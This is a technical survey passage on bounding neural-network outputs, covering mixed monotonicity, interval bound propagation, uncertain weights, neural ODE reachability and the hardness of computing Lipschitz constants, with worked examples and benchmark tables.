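Bounding one layer at a time discards the dependence between neurons at every layer. Treating several layers together preserves cancellation between neurons, but the resulting Jacobian is wider than a single layer's because computing it multiplies more intervals.

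The whole-network bound was better on [0, 1], but the layerwise bound is better on [−3, 3]. The slope of the first neuron ranges over [0.010, 1], and that of the second, including its weight of 1/2, over [0.090, 0.5]. Subtracting these intervals gives a derivative interval of [−0.490, 0.910]. The correction is 0.490 times the box's width of 6, or 2.94. The network's values at the two ends of the box are only −0.090 and 0.090, so the whole-network bound is about ±3.03. The layerwise bound adds the largest values of the two neurons, 0.995 and 0.905, and gives ±1.90.

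The layerwise bound is tighter here because tanh stays within [−1, 1], which is also why IBP was tighter on [0, 10]. On a box [−r, r], the whole-network bound is exact up to r = 0.88 and remains tighter than the layerwise bound until r is about 1.8. On [−3, 3] the algorithm returns ±1.90, which is still more than six times as wide as the true range of about ±0.30.

Sometimes a mixture beats both extremes. Suppose one more tanh neuron comes before the running example, so that h = tanh(x) and y = tanh(h) − tanh(h/2), with x again in [−3, 3]. This network has three layers and four possible decompositions:

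| Layers bounded together | Output bound |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 separately | ±1.220 |
| 1–2, then 3 | ±1.220 |
| 1, then 2–3 | ±0.452 |
| 1–3 | ±3.274 |
| Exact range | ±0.299 |

The best decomposition splits the network after the first layer, where tanh has compressed the range from ±3 to ±0.995. It bounds the last two layers together, which preserves most of the cancellation between them over a much narrower box. A verifier that tried only the two extremes would return ±1.220.

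### How far the guarantee reaches

Meyer states that the final box is the tightest that mixed monotonicity can produce from any decomposition into consecutive partial networks. The natural argument compares the algorithm with one fixed decomposition. If the algorithm's box lies inside the decomposition's box at every cut so far, then the algorithm's pre-activation intervals, slope intervals and Jacobian entries are at least as narrow as the decomposition's, because interval arithmetic never gives a wider result from narrower inputs. If the mixed-monotonicity form had the same property, the algorithm's box would also lie inside the decomposition's at the next cut, and so on to the output.

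Narrowing a derivative interval can loosen the mixed-monotonicity form's output bound, but only when the interval's midpoint changes sign, because the form chooses its two corners by that sign. For example, f(x) = −x/2 has the exact range [−0.5, 0] on [0, 1]. With the derivative interval [−1, 1.1], the midpoint is positive and the form gives [−1, 0.5]. Narrowing the interval to [−1, 0.9] makes the midpoint negative, which swaps the corners, and the form gives the wider bound [−1.4, 0.9].

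The argument therefore proves the guarantee only when the corner choices stay the same. If they change, the algorithm's tighter intermediate boxes could in principle lead to a looser final bound than some single decomposition would give, though the bound is sound either way. When one input has an uncertain sign, computing the bound for both corner choices and intersecting the results removes the problem with little extra computation, but n such inputs have 2ⁿ combinations, which is too many to compute for an image.

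### Is the method never looser than IBP?

Meyer also reports that his bounds are always at least as tight as those of IBP. This has a short proof for non-decreasing activations, such as ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and ELU (which maps an input z to z if it is positive and to eᶻ − 1 if it is negative).

When the partial network is layer l alone, each entry of its Jacobian is a slope times a weight. No slope is negative, so every entry has the sign of its weight or is zero, and all the corrections vanish. The form then evaluates each neuron at the corners where its pre-activation is smallest and largest, as IBP does, so the single-layer bound equals the IBP bound on any given box for layer l−1. Intersecting this bound with others cannot loosen it. The algorithm and IBP start from the same input box, and IBP never gives a wider output from a narrower input. By induction, the algorithm's box lies inside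 the IBP box at every layer.

The proof fails for activations that both fall and rise. SiLU falls until z = −1.2785 and rises after that. A single SiLU neuron with weight 1 and no bias is already a complete network in Meyer's definition, which puts an activation after the last layer too. Let its input range over [−2, 0]:

- SiLU is −0.238 at −2 and 0 at 0, with a minimum of −0.278 in between, so the exact range is [−0.278, 0].
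- The slope rises from −0.091 at −2 to 0.5 at 0, so the derivative interval is [−0.091, 0.5].
- The midpoint of this interval is positive, so the correction is 0.091 · 2 = 0.182.
- The mixed-monotonicity form gives [−0.238 − 0.182, 0 + 0.182] = [−0.420, 0.182].

This bound is more than twice as wide as the exact range. There is only one partial network, so the algorithm has no other bound to intersect it with. IBP gives the exact range if it uses Meyer's rule for functions that fall, rise and fall again. The rule works on both SiLU and its slope, and Meyer used it to extend IBP to SiLU for his experiments. For a single SiLU neuron, the mixed-monotonicity bound is looser than the IBP bound whenever −1.2785 lies strictly inside the neuron's pre-activation interval.

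Adding the IBP bound to the intersection in step 4 fixes this with little extra computation. The induction above then holds for every activation whose exact range over an interval the verifier can compute.

### Results on the competition networks

Meyer compared his algorithm with IBP, CROWN, ReluVal, Neurify and VeriNet. Neurify is ReluVal's successor, and VeriNet is a verifier for ReLU and S-shaped activations. Both carry bounds that are linear in the network's inputs forward through the layers. He ran the comparison on a laptop and measured only the width of the output box and the running time.

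The first test used three ReLU networks from the 2021 round of the verification competition. They classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and have 784 inputs, 10 outputs and 2, 4 or 6 hidden layers of 256 neurons. He ran every method on 250 images, letting each pixel vary by up to 0.03 in either direction. The percentages below give the share of images on which his bounds were at least as tight as those of the other method. The times are listed from the shallowest network to the deepest.

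| Compared with | 2 hidden layers | 4 hidden layers | 6 hidden layers | Its average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.012–0.025 s |
| ReluVal | 80% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 42–85 s |
| Neurify | 72.4% | 72% | 58.8% | 43–84 s |
| VeriNet | 70.4% | 54% | 15.6% | 0.012–0.026 s |
| CROWN | 70.4% | 54% | 15.6% | 0.78–10 s |

Mixed monotonicity took 15 to 69 seconds. Its bounds were 10 to 1,000 times tighter than those of IBP, so preserving the dependence between layers matters a lot on these networks. But its advantage over CROWN and VeriNet shrank quickly with depth. With six hidden layers, CROWN's bounds were strictly tighter on 84.4% of the images and took about a seventh of the time to compute. VeriNet had the same win rates as CROWN and was more than a thousand times faster than mixed monotonicity.

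The method did best on the shallow network, where its bounds were no looser than CROWN's on seven images out of ten. If there is time to compute both sets of bounds, intersecting them could therefore give tighter ones. The percentages don't measure how much tighter, because a small improvement in width counts the same as a large one.

The second test used a sigmoid network with 6 hidden layers of 200 neurons, with pixels varying by 0.012. ReluVal and Neurify don't support sigmoid. The paper's table lists 100% for mixed monotonicity against both VeriNet and CROWN, but neither returned a bound on any of the 250 images. Their pre-activation bounds had gone so far below zero that Matlab evaluated e^(−z) as infinity. The formula for the sigmoid's slope, e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z))², then divided infinity by infinity. The failures persisted with a perturbation a thousand times smaller.

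He attributes these failures to the looseness of the two methods. Looseness explains the extreme pre-activations, but the undefined result comes from the formula the program uses for the slope. Matlab would return 0 at such points if the slope were written as σ(z)·(1 − σ(z)), where σ is the sigmoid. Later results also suggest that the fault lay in the re-implementations. Shi and colleagues report that, on an MNIST sigmoid network of the same nominal size and at the same perturbation, CROWN proved 63 of 100 images robust and VeriNet proved 81. Neither method could have proved that many with pre-activations in the hundreds.

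### Results on random networks

To cover more shapes and activations, Meyer generated two sets of networks with random parameters. The 10,000 small networks have 1 to 5 layers, up to 10 inputs and outputs, and up to 30 neurons per hidden layer. The 1,000 large networks have 5 to 10 layers, 500 to 1,000 inputs, 10 to 50 outputs, and 100 to 200 neurons per hidden layer. Each input varied by 0.1 around a random centre. He tested every network with ReLU, tanh, ELU and SiLU. VeriNet and CROWN had no built-in support for ELU, so he wrote linear bounds for it. He left both tools out of the SiLU comparison.

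The first number in each cell below is the share of networks on which mixed monotonicity was at least as tight, and the second is the share on which it was strictly tighter.

| Compared with | ReLU | tanh | ELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks: IBP | 100% / 73% | 100% / 71% | 100% / 79% | 100% / 79% |
| Small networks: VeriNet | 43% / 12% | 32% / 11% | 40% / 19% | – |
| Small networks: CROWN | 43% / 12% | 31% / 10% | 38% / 17% | – |
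| Large networks: IBP | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Large networks: VeriNet | 0.1% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 98% / 79% | – |
| Large networks: CROWN | 0.1% / 0% | 100% / 2% | 100% / 100% | – |

On the small networks, mixed monotonicity gives strictly tighter bounds than IBP nearly as often as possible. If all depths were equally likely, about a fifth of these networks would have a single layer, where IBP is already exact for monotone activations, so mixed monotonicity could be strictly tighter on at most about 80% of them. Compared with CROWN on small ReLU networks, it was tighter in 12% of cases, equal in 31% and looser in 57%. Meyer describes the two methods as complementary because each gives tighter bounds on some networks.

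The SiLU column is surprising given the single-neuron example above. About 2,000 of the small networks should have had one layer, and any of these with a pre-activation interval containing −1.2785 should have given a looser bound than IBP. Perhaps the random weights kept the pre-activations away from that point, or the code also used the IBP bounds. The 100% result holds for this sample but can't establish a general rule.

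Mixed monotonicity and IBP gave equally tight bounds on every large network, so none of the longer partial networks improved the result. IBP alone would have matched mixed monotonicity's good scores against VeriNet and CROWN on the large tanh and ELU networks. IBP took 0.016 to 0.018 milliseconds per neuron, compared with 29 to 34 for mixed monotonicity.

A likely reason is that the boxes inside these networks become very wide. Most slope intervals then cover nearly all the slopes the activation can have, few derivatives keep their sign, and the corrections add up over hundreds of inputs. As a result, the single-layer bounds are the tightest at every layer, as they were in the running example on [−3, 3]. For tanh, Meyer notes that saturation makes the methods return approximately equal bounds. A tanh output neuron's value always lies in [−1, 1], so the bounds are about equal once every method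 returns roughly that interval. With ReLU, which has no upper limit, CROWN's bounds were strictly tighter on 99.9% of the large networks.

The 100% against CROWN on large ELU networks again counts failures. CROWN returned no result on any of these networks, partly because Meyer's version couldn't handle a horizontal bounding line. The comparison with VeriNet on ELU does show that linear bounds can be looser than plain intervals on wide boxes, at least with the linear bounds Meyer supplied.

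### What the comparison leaves out

The original tools are written in C, Python and Matlab, so Meyer re-implemented their bounding methods in Matlab from the descriptions in the papers. This makes the comparison of widths more uniform, but the running times may differ a lot from those of the original programs, particularly on a GPU.

He also switched off all splitting. ReluVal was designed to split the input box many times, and its bound on an unsplit box is weak evidence of how soon it can prove a property. In the running example, the algorithm's bound on [−3, 3] is ±1.90. Cutting the box into six pieces of width 1 and running the algorithm on each reduces this to ±0.50. If a looser bound takes a hundredth of the time to compute, it can be computed on a hundred times as many pieces in the same total time. The experiments don't show whether this would prove more properties than a tighter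 bound on fewer pieces.

The comparison also leaves out optimised slopes. Its version of CROWN chooses the lower line of each unstable ReLU by a fixed rule, whereas α-CROWN treats the slopes of these lines as adjustable parameters. LeCates and Wu describe how Luna adjusts them. Luna recomputes all the bounds with the current slopes, uses the gradient of the output bound to update the slopes, and resets any slope outside [0, 1] to the nearest allowed value. It runs this procedure once for the lower output bounds and once for the upper ones, because the best slopes usually differ.

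The optimisation can leave some intermediate bounds looser than they started. Luna therefore keeps the tighter of the new bound and the best earlier one at each neuron, applying the same intersection principle as Meyer's fourth step. On 60 problems with fully connected ReLU networks of 575,000 to 1.1 million parameters, Luna took 8.4 seconds on average for 20 rounds of optimisation. Meyer's method took 69 seconds per image on the deepest of the three competition ReLU networks he tested, which has about 530,000 weights. Much of that difference may come from hardware, since LeCates and Wu used 40 processor cores. Still, optimised linear bounds are now practical for networks of this size.

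Finally, he left out methods that use sets with more structure than a box. Zonotopes, for example, are linear transformations of boxes, so they can represent linear relations between neurons. They were already in use in 2021.

### General activations since 2022

Meyer published the method in *IEEE Control Systems Letters* in 2022 and presented its generality as its main strength. It applies to any Lipschitz-continuous activation, and with the slope rule, a user has to supply very little to add a new one. Linear bound propagation instead needs two bounding lines for every possible pre-activation interval. VeriNet needed several hundred lines of code to find the best bounding lines for S-shaped functions.

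Progress since then has come from two directions, one of which is splitting activations other than ReLU. Smooth activations have no obvious place to split, unlike ReLU, which has a kink. Shi and colleagues choose the split point that makes the bounding lines on the two sides fit most closely, and store these points in a lookup table before verification starts. They tested this on CIFAR-10 images that plain CROWN had failed to verify. On networks with four layers of 100 neurons, splitting raised the number verified out of 100 from 28 to 58 for sigmoid, from 25 to 49 for tanh, and from 44 to 82 for GELU, a smooth non-monotone activation similar to SiLU.

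The other direction is automatic construction of the bounding lines. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, start from any slope m and shift the line until it lies above the activation. The smallest sufficient offset is

b(m) = the maximum of σ(z) − m·z over [l, u]

This maximum occurs at an endpoint or at a point where σ′(z) = m. For tanh, sigmoid and ELU, a formula gives those points, so the method only has to compare a few values. SiLU and GELU have no such formula, so the method uses a bound on the activation's slope to enclose the activation between two piecewise-linear functions, and finds the offsets from these. It builds the enclosure once, before optimisation starts. For lower lines, the method uses a minimum instead of a maximum. Every slope gives a sound line, so gradient descent can adjust the slopes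 without further checks.

On convolutional MNIST networks, with 100 images per activation, this method verified 76 images for SiLU, compared with 47 for α-CROWN. For Mish, another smooth non-monotone activation, the counts were 66 and 6, and for GELU they were 75 and 70. α-CROWN builds its bounds for SiLU and Mish by breaking the function into simpler operations, each of which adds looseness. It didn't support ELU, while the new method verified 64 of 100 images on an ELU network. The new method was slower on the SiLU runs, taking 5,860 seconds in total, compared with 3,959 for α-CROWN.

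These results remove much of what set mixed monotonicity apart. The new method also requires little from the user, either a Lipschitz constant or a formula for the points where the slope equals m, and it produces linear bounds that a verifier can optimise. Kern and colleagues needed 154 lines of code for a set of activations that take 1,340 in α-CROWN. They did not test mixed monotonicity, so there is no direct comparison of tightness. But Meyer's criticism of hand-written bounds still applied in June 2026 to α-CROWN, the leading verifier's bounding method, because it did not support ELU and did poorly on Mish.

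The annual competition shows only part of this, because most of its networks still use ReLU. The 2026 overview by Ladner and colleagues lists ReLU, sigmoid, softmax and trigonometric functions, among others, but describes no network as using tanh, ELU, SiLU or GELU. It describes two of the 13 ranked tools, Bright and nnenum, as verifiers for ReLU networks only.

The leading tools combine fast bounds with extensive splitting. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe an addition to α,β-CROWN that discards the parts of a subproblem where no violation can occur and tightens the bounds on intermediate layers. It more than halved the total running time on one group of control problems. α,β-CROWN won the competition in both 2025 and 2026. vibecheck, which combines optimised slopes, zonotopes, splitting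 and exact solvers, came second in 2026. Its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding agent. That makes ease of programming, one of Meyer's main arguments, a weaker reason to choose a bounding method.

The interval Jacobian can use interval weights, whatever the activation function, because its factors are already intervals. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (2023) extends the partial-network approach to this case.

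## Uncertain weights and neural ordinary differential equations

If each weight and bias can lie anywhere in its own interval, a bound on the output has to hold for every network those intervals allow. Meyer wants such bounds for safe training, which keeps a property true while the weights change, and for repair, which looks for the smallest change that makes an unsafe network safe. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* provides the bounding step that both would need.

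### Derivatives with respect to weights and biases

The method treats every weight and bias as an extra input. For the partial network from layer k to layer l, the inputs are the outputs of layer k−1 and all the weights and biases in layers k to l. The interval Jacobian has one column for each of these inputs.

The chain rule gives these columns layer by layer. Neuron i of layer l has the pre-activation

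z_i = Σ_j w_ij·x_j + b_i

where x_j is output j of layer l−1. The derivative of z_i with respect to b_i is 1, and its derivative with respect to w_ij is x_j. The algorithm has already bounded x_j by the time it reaches layer l, so it uses that interval. Anything earlier in the partial network affects z_i only through the outputs x_j, so the algorithm multiplies the Jacobian of layers k to l−1 by the interval weights of layer l. Before the activation, the interval Jacobian is therefore

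G(k,l) = [ W(l)·J(k,l−1) | x_1·I | … | x_n·I | I ]

where I is the identity matrix and the bars separate blocks of columns. Multiplying G(k,l) by the activation-derivative intervals gives J(k,l). The algorithm then applies the mixed-monotonicity form to every partial network and intersects the results, as it does for fixed weights. Each corner is now an input plus a complete set of weights and biases, so the two evaluations for each output use two different members of the family.

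A layer with n neurons and n inputs adds n² + n columns to the Jacobian. For a network with 100 inputs and 10 layers of 100 neurons, the Jacobian has 100 rows and 101,100 columns, compared with 100 columns for fixed weights. At the last layer, the algorithm needs a Jacobian for each of the ten partial networks that end there. With 8 bytes per endpoint, these matrices take up 890 MB, which is close to the 901 MB that Meyer measured. The largest networks he tested were this size, used SiLU activations and took 47 minutes each. He found that for L layers of n neurons, memory grows roughly as n³L² and running time as n³L³.

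### One neuron by hand

Take a single neuron y = tanh(w·x) with x in [1, 2] and w in [0.5, 1]. The pre-activation lies in [0.5, 2], where the slope of tanh lies in [0.071, 0.786]. The two derivatives are

- with respect to x: [0.071, 0.786] · [0.5, 1] = [0.035, 0.786]
- with respect to w: [0.071, 0.786] · [1, 2] = [0.071, 1.573]

Both are positive, so the output is smallest at x = 1, w = 0.5 and largest at x = 2, w = 1. This gives the exact range, [0.462, 0.964].

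Now let w range over [−0.5, 1], so that its sign is uncertain. The pre-activation lies in [−1, 2] and the slope in [0.071, 1]. The derivative with respect to w is still positive, but the derivative with respect to x is now [−0.5, 1]. The form evaluates the neuron at x = 1, w = −0.5 and at x = 2, w = 1, and adds a correction of 0.5 at each end:

[−0.462 − 0.5, 0.964 + 0.5] = [−0.962, 1.464]

The exact range is [−0.762, 0.964], and tanh can never reach the upper bound of 1.464. IBP gives the exact range here because x and w each occur only once in the product.

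The proof that the algorithm's bounds are never looser than IBP's for non-decreasing activations therefore fails when a weight's interval contains zero. As with SiLU, intersecting the bounds with the IBP box at every layer restores the guarantee.

### Why error-based symbolic propagation falls behind

Meyer found no existing method to compare with, so he extended error-based symbolic interval propagation (ESIP), the method behind VeriNet. With fixed weights, ESIP stores one linear expression in the network's inputs for each neuron, plus a list of errors. The expression follows the lower bounding line of every activation, and each error records how far one activation can rise above that line. To bound a pre-activation, ESIP evaluates the expression over the input box, then adds the negative errors to the lower end and the positive errors to the upper end. A network with n₀ inputs needs n₀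 + 1 coefficients per expression, regardless of the layer's depth.

Uncertain weights make these expressions much longer. Multiplying x by an uncertain weight w gives w·x, which the next layer turns into products of the form w′·w·x. ESIP needs a coefficient for every such product, so with n inputs and L layers of n neurons, each expression has 1 + n + n² + … + n^(2L+1) coefficients. For three layers of 20 neurons, the matrix of coefficients would take up 215 GB. The interval Jacobian of the same network has only 25,600 entries because it has one column per parameter instead of one per product of parameters.

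Meyer compared the two methods on ReLU networks with 20 inputs and 20 neurons per layer. He drew random intervals within [−1, 1] for the inputs, weights and biases, and averaged the results over ten runs. In each cell below, the first number is for mixed monotonicity and the second for ESIP.

| Layers | Width of the output box | Time (s) | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2 / 21.2 | 0.067 / 0.79 | 0.16 / 0.22 |
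| 2 | 201 / 263 | 0.25 / 368 | 0.46 / 81 |
| 3 | 2,144 / – | 0.64 / – | 0.90 / over 16,000 |

With three layers, ESIP ran out of memory and crashed. With two layers, it took about 1,500 times as long on average, although the paper's text gives a factor of up to 7,000. This reverses the ranking for fixed weights, where VeriNet was far faster than mixed monotonicity and often gave tighter bounds.

The growth in the number of products explains the time and memory. It probably also explains the looser bounds, because expanding a product such as w·(h + b) into w·h + w·b repeats the weight w, which causes dependency loss.

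The tie at one layer is harder to explain, because ESIP is exact there and the hand calculation shows that mixed monotonicity can be looser when a weight's sign is uncertain. Perhaps few of the random intervals contained zero, or the code also used the IBP bounds.

The width of the mixed-monotonicity box grows about tenfold with each layer and reaches 4.4 × 10¹⁰ at ten layers. Some of this growth is real, because the family includes networks whose weights are all at the upper ends of their intervals. But Meyer reports neither the true ranges nor the widths from IBP, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the width is overestimation. Training steps and repairs would involve much narrower weight intervals than this experiment uses.

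### A box that moves with the differential equation

In a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), the network f gives the rate at which a state x changes:

x′(t) = f(x(t))

The output of a neural ODE is its state at a final time T. The reachable set contains all the final states that can result from a given box of initial states. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE*, bound this set with a box whose lower corner p(t) and upper corner q(t) move over time.

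A trajectory can leave the box through the face where x_i = p_i only if x_i has a lower rate of change than p_i. It therefore cannot leave through this face if the rate of change of p_i is no higher than the lowest value of f_i on the face. Likewise, it cannot leave through the opposite face if the rate of change of q_i is no lower than the highest value of f_i there.

The mixed-monotonicity form provides both limits from an interval Jacobian of f. Let g_i(p, q) be the lower bound that it gives for f_i on the lower face, which is the value of f_i at one corner minus a correction. Swapping the arguments gives the upper bound on the opposite face, g_i(q, p). The corners then follow the larger system

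p′ = g(p, q), q′ = g(q, p)

starting from the two corners of the initial box. A state with n coordinates gives 2n equations, and one trajectory of this system encloses every trajectory of the neural ODE. The derivative of f_i with respect to x_i itself plays no role, because x_i is constant on the face.

In *Mixed Monotonicity for Reachability and Safety in Dynamical Systems*, Coogan proves the enclosure by comparing trajectories of the larger system. If p and q start at the same state, both follow the original system's trajectory from that state. The larger system preserves the order between starting points, so corners that start on either side of the state stay on either side of its trajectory. In practice a numerical solver computes the corners, so the bound is guaranteed only up to the solver's error.

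The interval Jacobian must hold for every state a trajectory can visit before time T, so the method first needs a rough enclosure of these states, called a reachable tube. *TNODEV* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026), which presents a verifier of the same name, obtains the tube from CORA, a toolbox that encloses trajectories in zonotopes.

A wide tube loosens the bounds. One of Coogan's examples contains the equation x₁′ = x₂² + 2, whose right-hand side is never below 2. Suppose x₂ currently lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. If the derivative bound must cover x₂ in [−5, 5], the derivative interval is [−10, 10] and the form's lower bound on the rate is −7.75. A derivative bound for the current box alone would raise that lower bound to 1.25.

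### Rotation and the boundary of the initial set

Boxes fit rotating sets badly, even when the Jacobian is exact. Consider the system x₁′ = −x₂, x₂′ = x₁, which rotates the plane without stretching it. The derivatives have known signs, so there is no correction. But the box's width in each direction grows at a rate equal to its width in the other, so the width of a square box grows as eᵗ. At t = 1 the box is 2.72 times as wide as at the start, while the smallest box around the rotated square is only 1.38 times as wide. After a full turn the square is back where it began, but the computed box is 535 times as wide as the square. This excess growth, called the wrapping effect, occurs because the box at each moment includes corners that no trajectory has reached, and the larger system carries those corners forward.

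Propagating only the boundary of the initial box can reduce this loss. Trajectories of a neural ODE never merge and can be followed backwards in time, so the map from initial to final states is a homeomorphism (a continuous map with a continuous inverse). It therefore sends the boundary of the initial box to the boundary of the reachable set. A verifier can bound each of the box's 2n faces separately and take the smallest box around the results, which also contains the images of all interior points. Each face has zero width in one direction, so wrapping initially adds less to its bounds. For the rotation at t = 1, the four edges of the square give a box 2.38 times as wide as the initial one, instead of 2.72 times.

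### Measured tightness and time

Sayed and colleagues tested the method on two systems with tanh activations. The first has two state variables and trajectories that form a spiral, and runs for 1 second. The second, the fixed-point attractor (FPA), has five state variables and runs for 2 seconds. They used the interval toolbox TIRA in three ways:

- The single-step variant follows the corners from time 0 to T in one run.
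- The incremental variant divides this period into steps and starts each step from the box that the last one produced.
- The boundary variant runs the single-step method on each face of the initial box.

They also tried sampled-data mixed monotonicity, which treats the final state as a function of the initial state and applies the form to that function. This method needs bounds on the derivatives of the final state with respect to the initial state, rather than on the Jacobian of f.

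The comparison tools were CORA and NNV 2.0. NNV 2.0 uses star sets, which are linear images of sets defined by linear inequalities. It incorporates the neural ODE method that Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*. In the table, a lower size score means a tighter over-approximation. The three FPA scores are for different pairs of state variables.

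| Method | Spiral: size | FPA: size | Spiral: time (s) | FPA: time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 1.61 | 1.33, 1.11, 1.13 | 19.64 | 13.22 |
| CORA, boundary | 1.15 | 1.18, 0.99, 1.08 | 70.83 | 109.1 |
| NNV 2.0 | 1.71 | 2.52, 8.74, 2.43 | 17.25 | 11.98 |
| Mixed monotonicity, single-step | 24.59 | 2.29, 2.30, 1.79 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Mixed monotonicity, incremental | 24.59 | 2.29, 2.30, 1.79 | 63.13 | 25.41 |
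| Mixed monotonicity, boundary | 12.05 | 2.29, 2.30, 1.79 | 2.84 | 7.06 |
| Sampled-data, single-step | 12.14 | 33.57, 40.67, 8.05 | 0.95 | 1.34 |
| Sampled-data, incremental | 23.24 | 18.92, 43.64, 5.50 | 111.16 | 48.06 |
| Sampled-data, boundary | 12.14 | 33.57, 40.67, 8.05 | 4.35 | 12.76 |

On the spiral, the single-step variant was 30 times faster than CORA, but its size score was 15 times higher, as expected for a rotating system. On FPA, it was 16 times faster, with scores only 1.6 to 2.1 times as high, and its bounds were tighter than those of NNV 2.0 for all three pairs. The poster gives a speed-up of 131 times on FPA, but that figure compares the single-step variant with CORA's slower boundary variant.

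Using the boundary halved the score on the spiral and took about four times as long, which matches the four edges of the initial box. On FPA it changed nothing. The incremental variant gave the same scores as the single-step one but took 96 times as long on the spiral. This is probably because it used the same Jacobian bounds in every step, so restarting the larger system from its current state just continued the same trajectory. Recomputing the bounds over a smaller tube for each step could tighten the result.

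*TNODEV* repeats the comparison and finds the same pattern. On the spiral, mixed monotonicity took 0.30 seconds, compared with 4.20 for NNV 2.0 and 24.99 for CORA, and its box was about four times as wide per dimension. These times should be compared with caution, because the method gets its reachable tube from CORA. A CORA run like the one in the comparison can't fit into 0.30 seconds, so the measurement either leaves out the tube or uses one that is much faster to compute.

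### Splitting the initial box

TNODEV uses the time saved to split the initial box wherever the bound is inconclusive. Its most effective splitting rule resembles ReluVal's smear value, but uses the derivatives of f instead of those of the final output. On a 12-dimensional model of a cart balancing a pole, this rule proved the property in 63 rounds and 56 seconds, while always splitting the widest side took 2,037 rounds and 164 seconds. A third rule estimates how the width of the output box changes as the initial box moves. It requires an extra reachability computation for every dimension and failed to finish on four of the six test systems.

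The method did worst on image classifiers that contain a large linear differential equation. Sayed and colleagues tested two MNIST networks in which this layer has 676 and 1,690 state variables. When every pixel could vary, they could not verify any image with the larger system of corners, and they attribute this to the wrapping effect. They replaced that system with the linear equation's exact solution, x(T) = M·x(0) + c, where M is a matrix exponential, and enclosed the result in the smallest possible box.

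With pixels varying by 0.5/255, this box method verified 30 of 50 images on the larger network at 0.83 seconds each, while NNV 2.0 verified all 50 at 166 seconds each. Neither tool split the input. At twice the perturbation, the box method verified only 1 image, while NNV 2.0 still verified all 50. Wrapping over time can't explain the remaining gap, because the exact solution takes a single step. Even the smallest box discards the relations between state variables, which star sets preserve for the final layer.

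## Fast-Lip and RecurJac: tighter bounds on each entry of the Jacobian

The methods described so far multiply intervals to get the Jacobian, so any looseness in that product carries over to their output bounds. Two methods from 2018 bound this product more tightly. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lip, and *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018; published at AAAI 2019) refined it into an algorithm of the same name. Both run in polynomial time, but neither computes the tightest possible bounds, because that problem is hard even for small networks.

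### Why exact bounds are hard to compute

The exact range of a derivative over a box depends on which slopes can occur together for some input. Most methods instead let each slope take any value in its interval, independently of the others. We call these free slopes.

If the slopes can vary independently, an entry of the Jacobian is linear in each slope separately, so it is largest when every slope is at one end of its interval. A network with n unstable neurons has 2ⁿ such combinations, about a million for 20 neurons and 10⁹⁰ for 300. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, split the problem into pairs of neighbouring layers and still search every combination only for layers of up to 20 neurons.

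For a network with one hidden layer, the maximum of a single entry is easy to find, because each slope multiplies one fixed number. The sum of the entries' absolute values is much harder to maximise, because all the entries share the same slopes, and a slope that increases one entry may reduce another. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang that maximising this sum is equivalent to Max-Cut, an NP-complete problem about dividing the nodes of a graph into two groups.

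With a second hidden layer, even a single entry of the Jacobian is hard to maximise over free slopes. A sum of absolute values |a₁| + |a₂| + … is the maximum of t₁a₁ + t₂a₂ + … over numbers t between −1 and 1. Each t can be the difference between the slopes of two unstable neurons with opposite incoming weights and equal outgoing weights, since that difference ranges over [−1, 1]. Maximising one derivative through a second hidden layer can therefore be equivalent to maximising a sum of absolute derivatives.

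The problem remains hard when the slopes are restricted to those that actual inputs produce. Scaman and Virmaux proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with one hidden layer is below a given number. The Lipschitz constant is the largest change in the output per unit of input change. For a network with one input and one output, it is the largest absolute derivative.

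Depth alone can make the Lipschitz constant hard to compute, even for a network with one input. If such a network has one hidden layer, its derivative changes only where a neuron switches, so a program can check every piece. A deep network can divide the input range into exponentially many pieces. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) uses this to encode a logic problem in a network with a single input. Each piece represents one assignment of true and false to the variables, and its slope is proportional to the number of clauses it satisfies. The steepest slope therefore gives the largest number of clauses that can be satisfied together. Approximating that number within a factor of 22/21 is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within about 5% of the true Lipschitz constant.

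With many inputs, the guarantee can be much worse. Jordan and Dimakis proved that if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the constant within a factor that grows almost linearly with the size of the network. The hypothesis states that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported that an OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026 and that OpenAI checked the proof in Lean. The reported algorithm for 3-SAT is subexponential but not polynomial, so it leaves P versus NP open.

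The inapproximability result still holds because it doesn't need the hypothesis. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) states that approximation within the same factor is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers, and adds that approximation within any factor is NP-hard. Such an approximation would have to return 0 for a constant network and a positive number for any other, and telling the two apart is NP-hard. The same paper also used the hypothesis to show that, for one hidden layer, the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to the number of inputs, but that bound is no longer supported.

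Jordan and Dimakis also built LipMIP, which computes the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with one output. LipMIP writes the network and its derivative as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU's slope becomes a variable that equals 0 or 1 depending on the sign of the neuron's input, so the program allows only combinations of slopes that can occur. LipMIP takes exponential time in the worst case, but stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound. Jordan and Dimakis don't expect it to handle the largest image classifiers, and propose it as a reference for measuring how loose the faster methods are.

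### Fast-Lip

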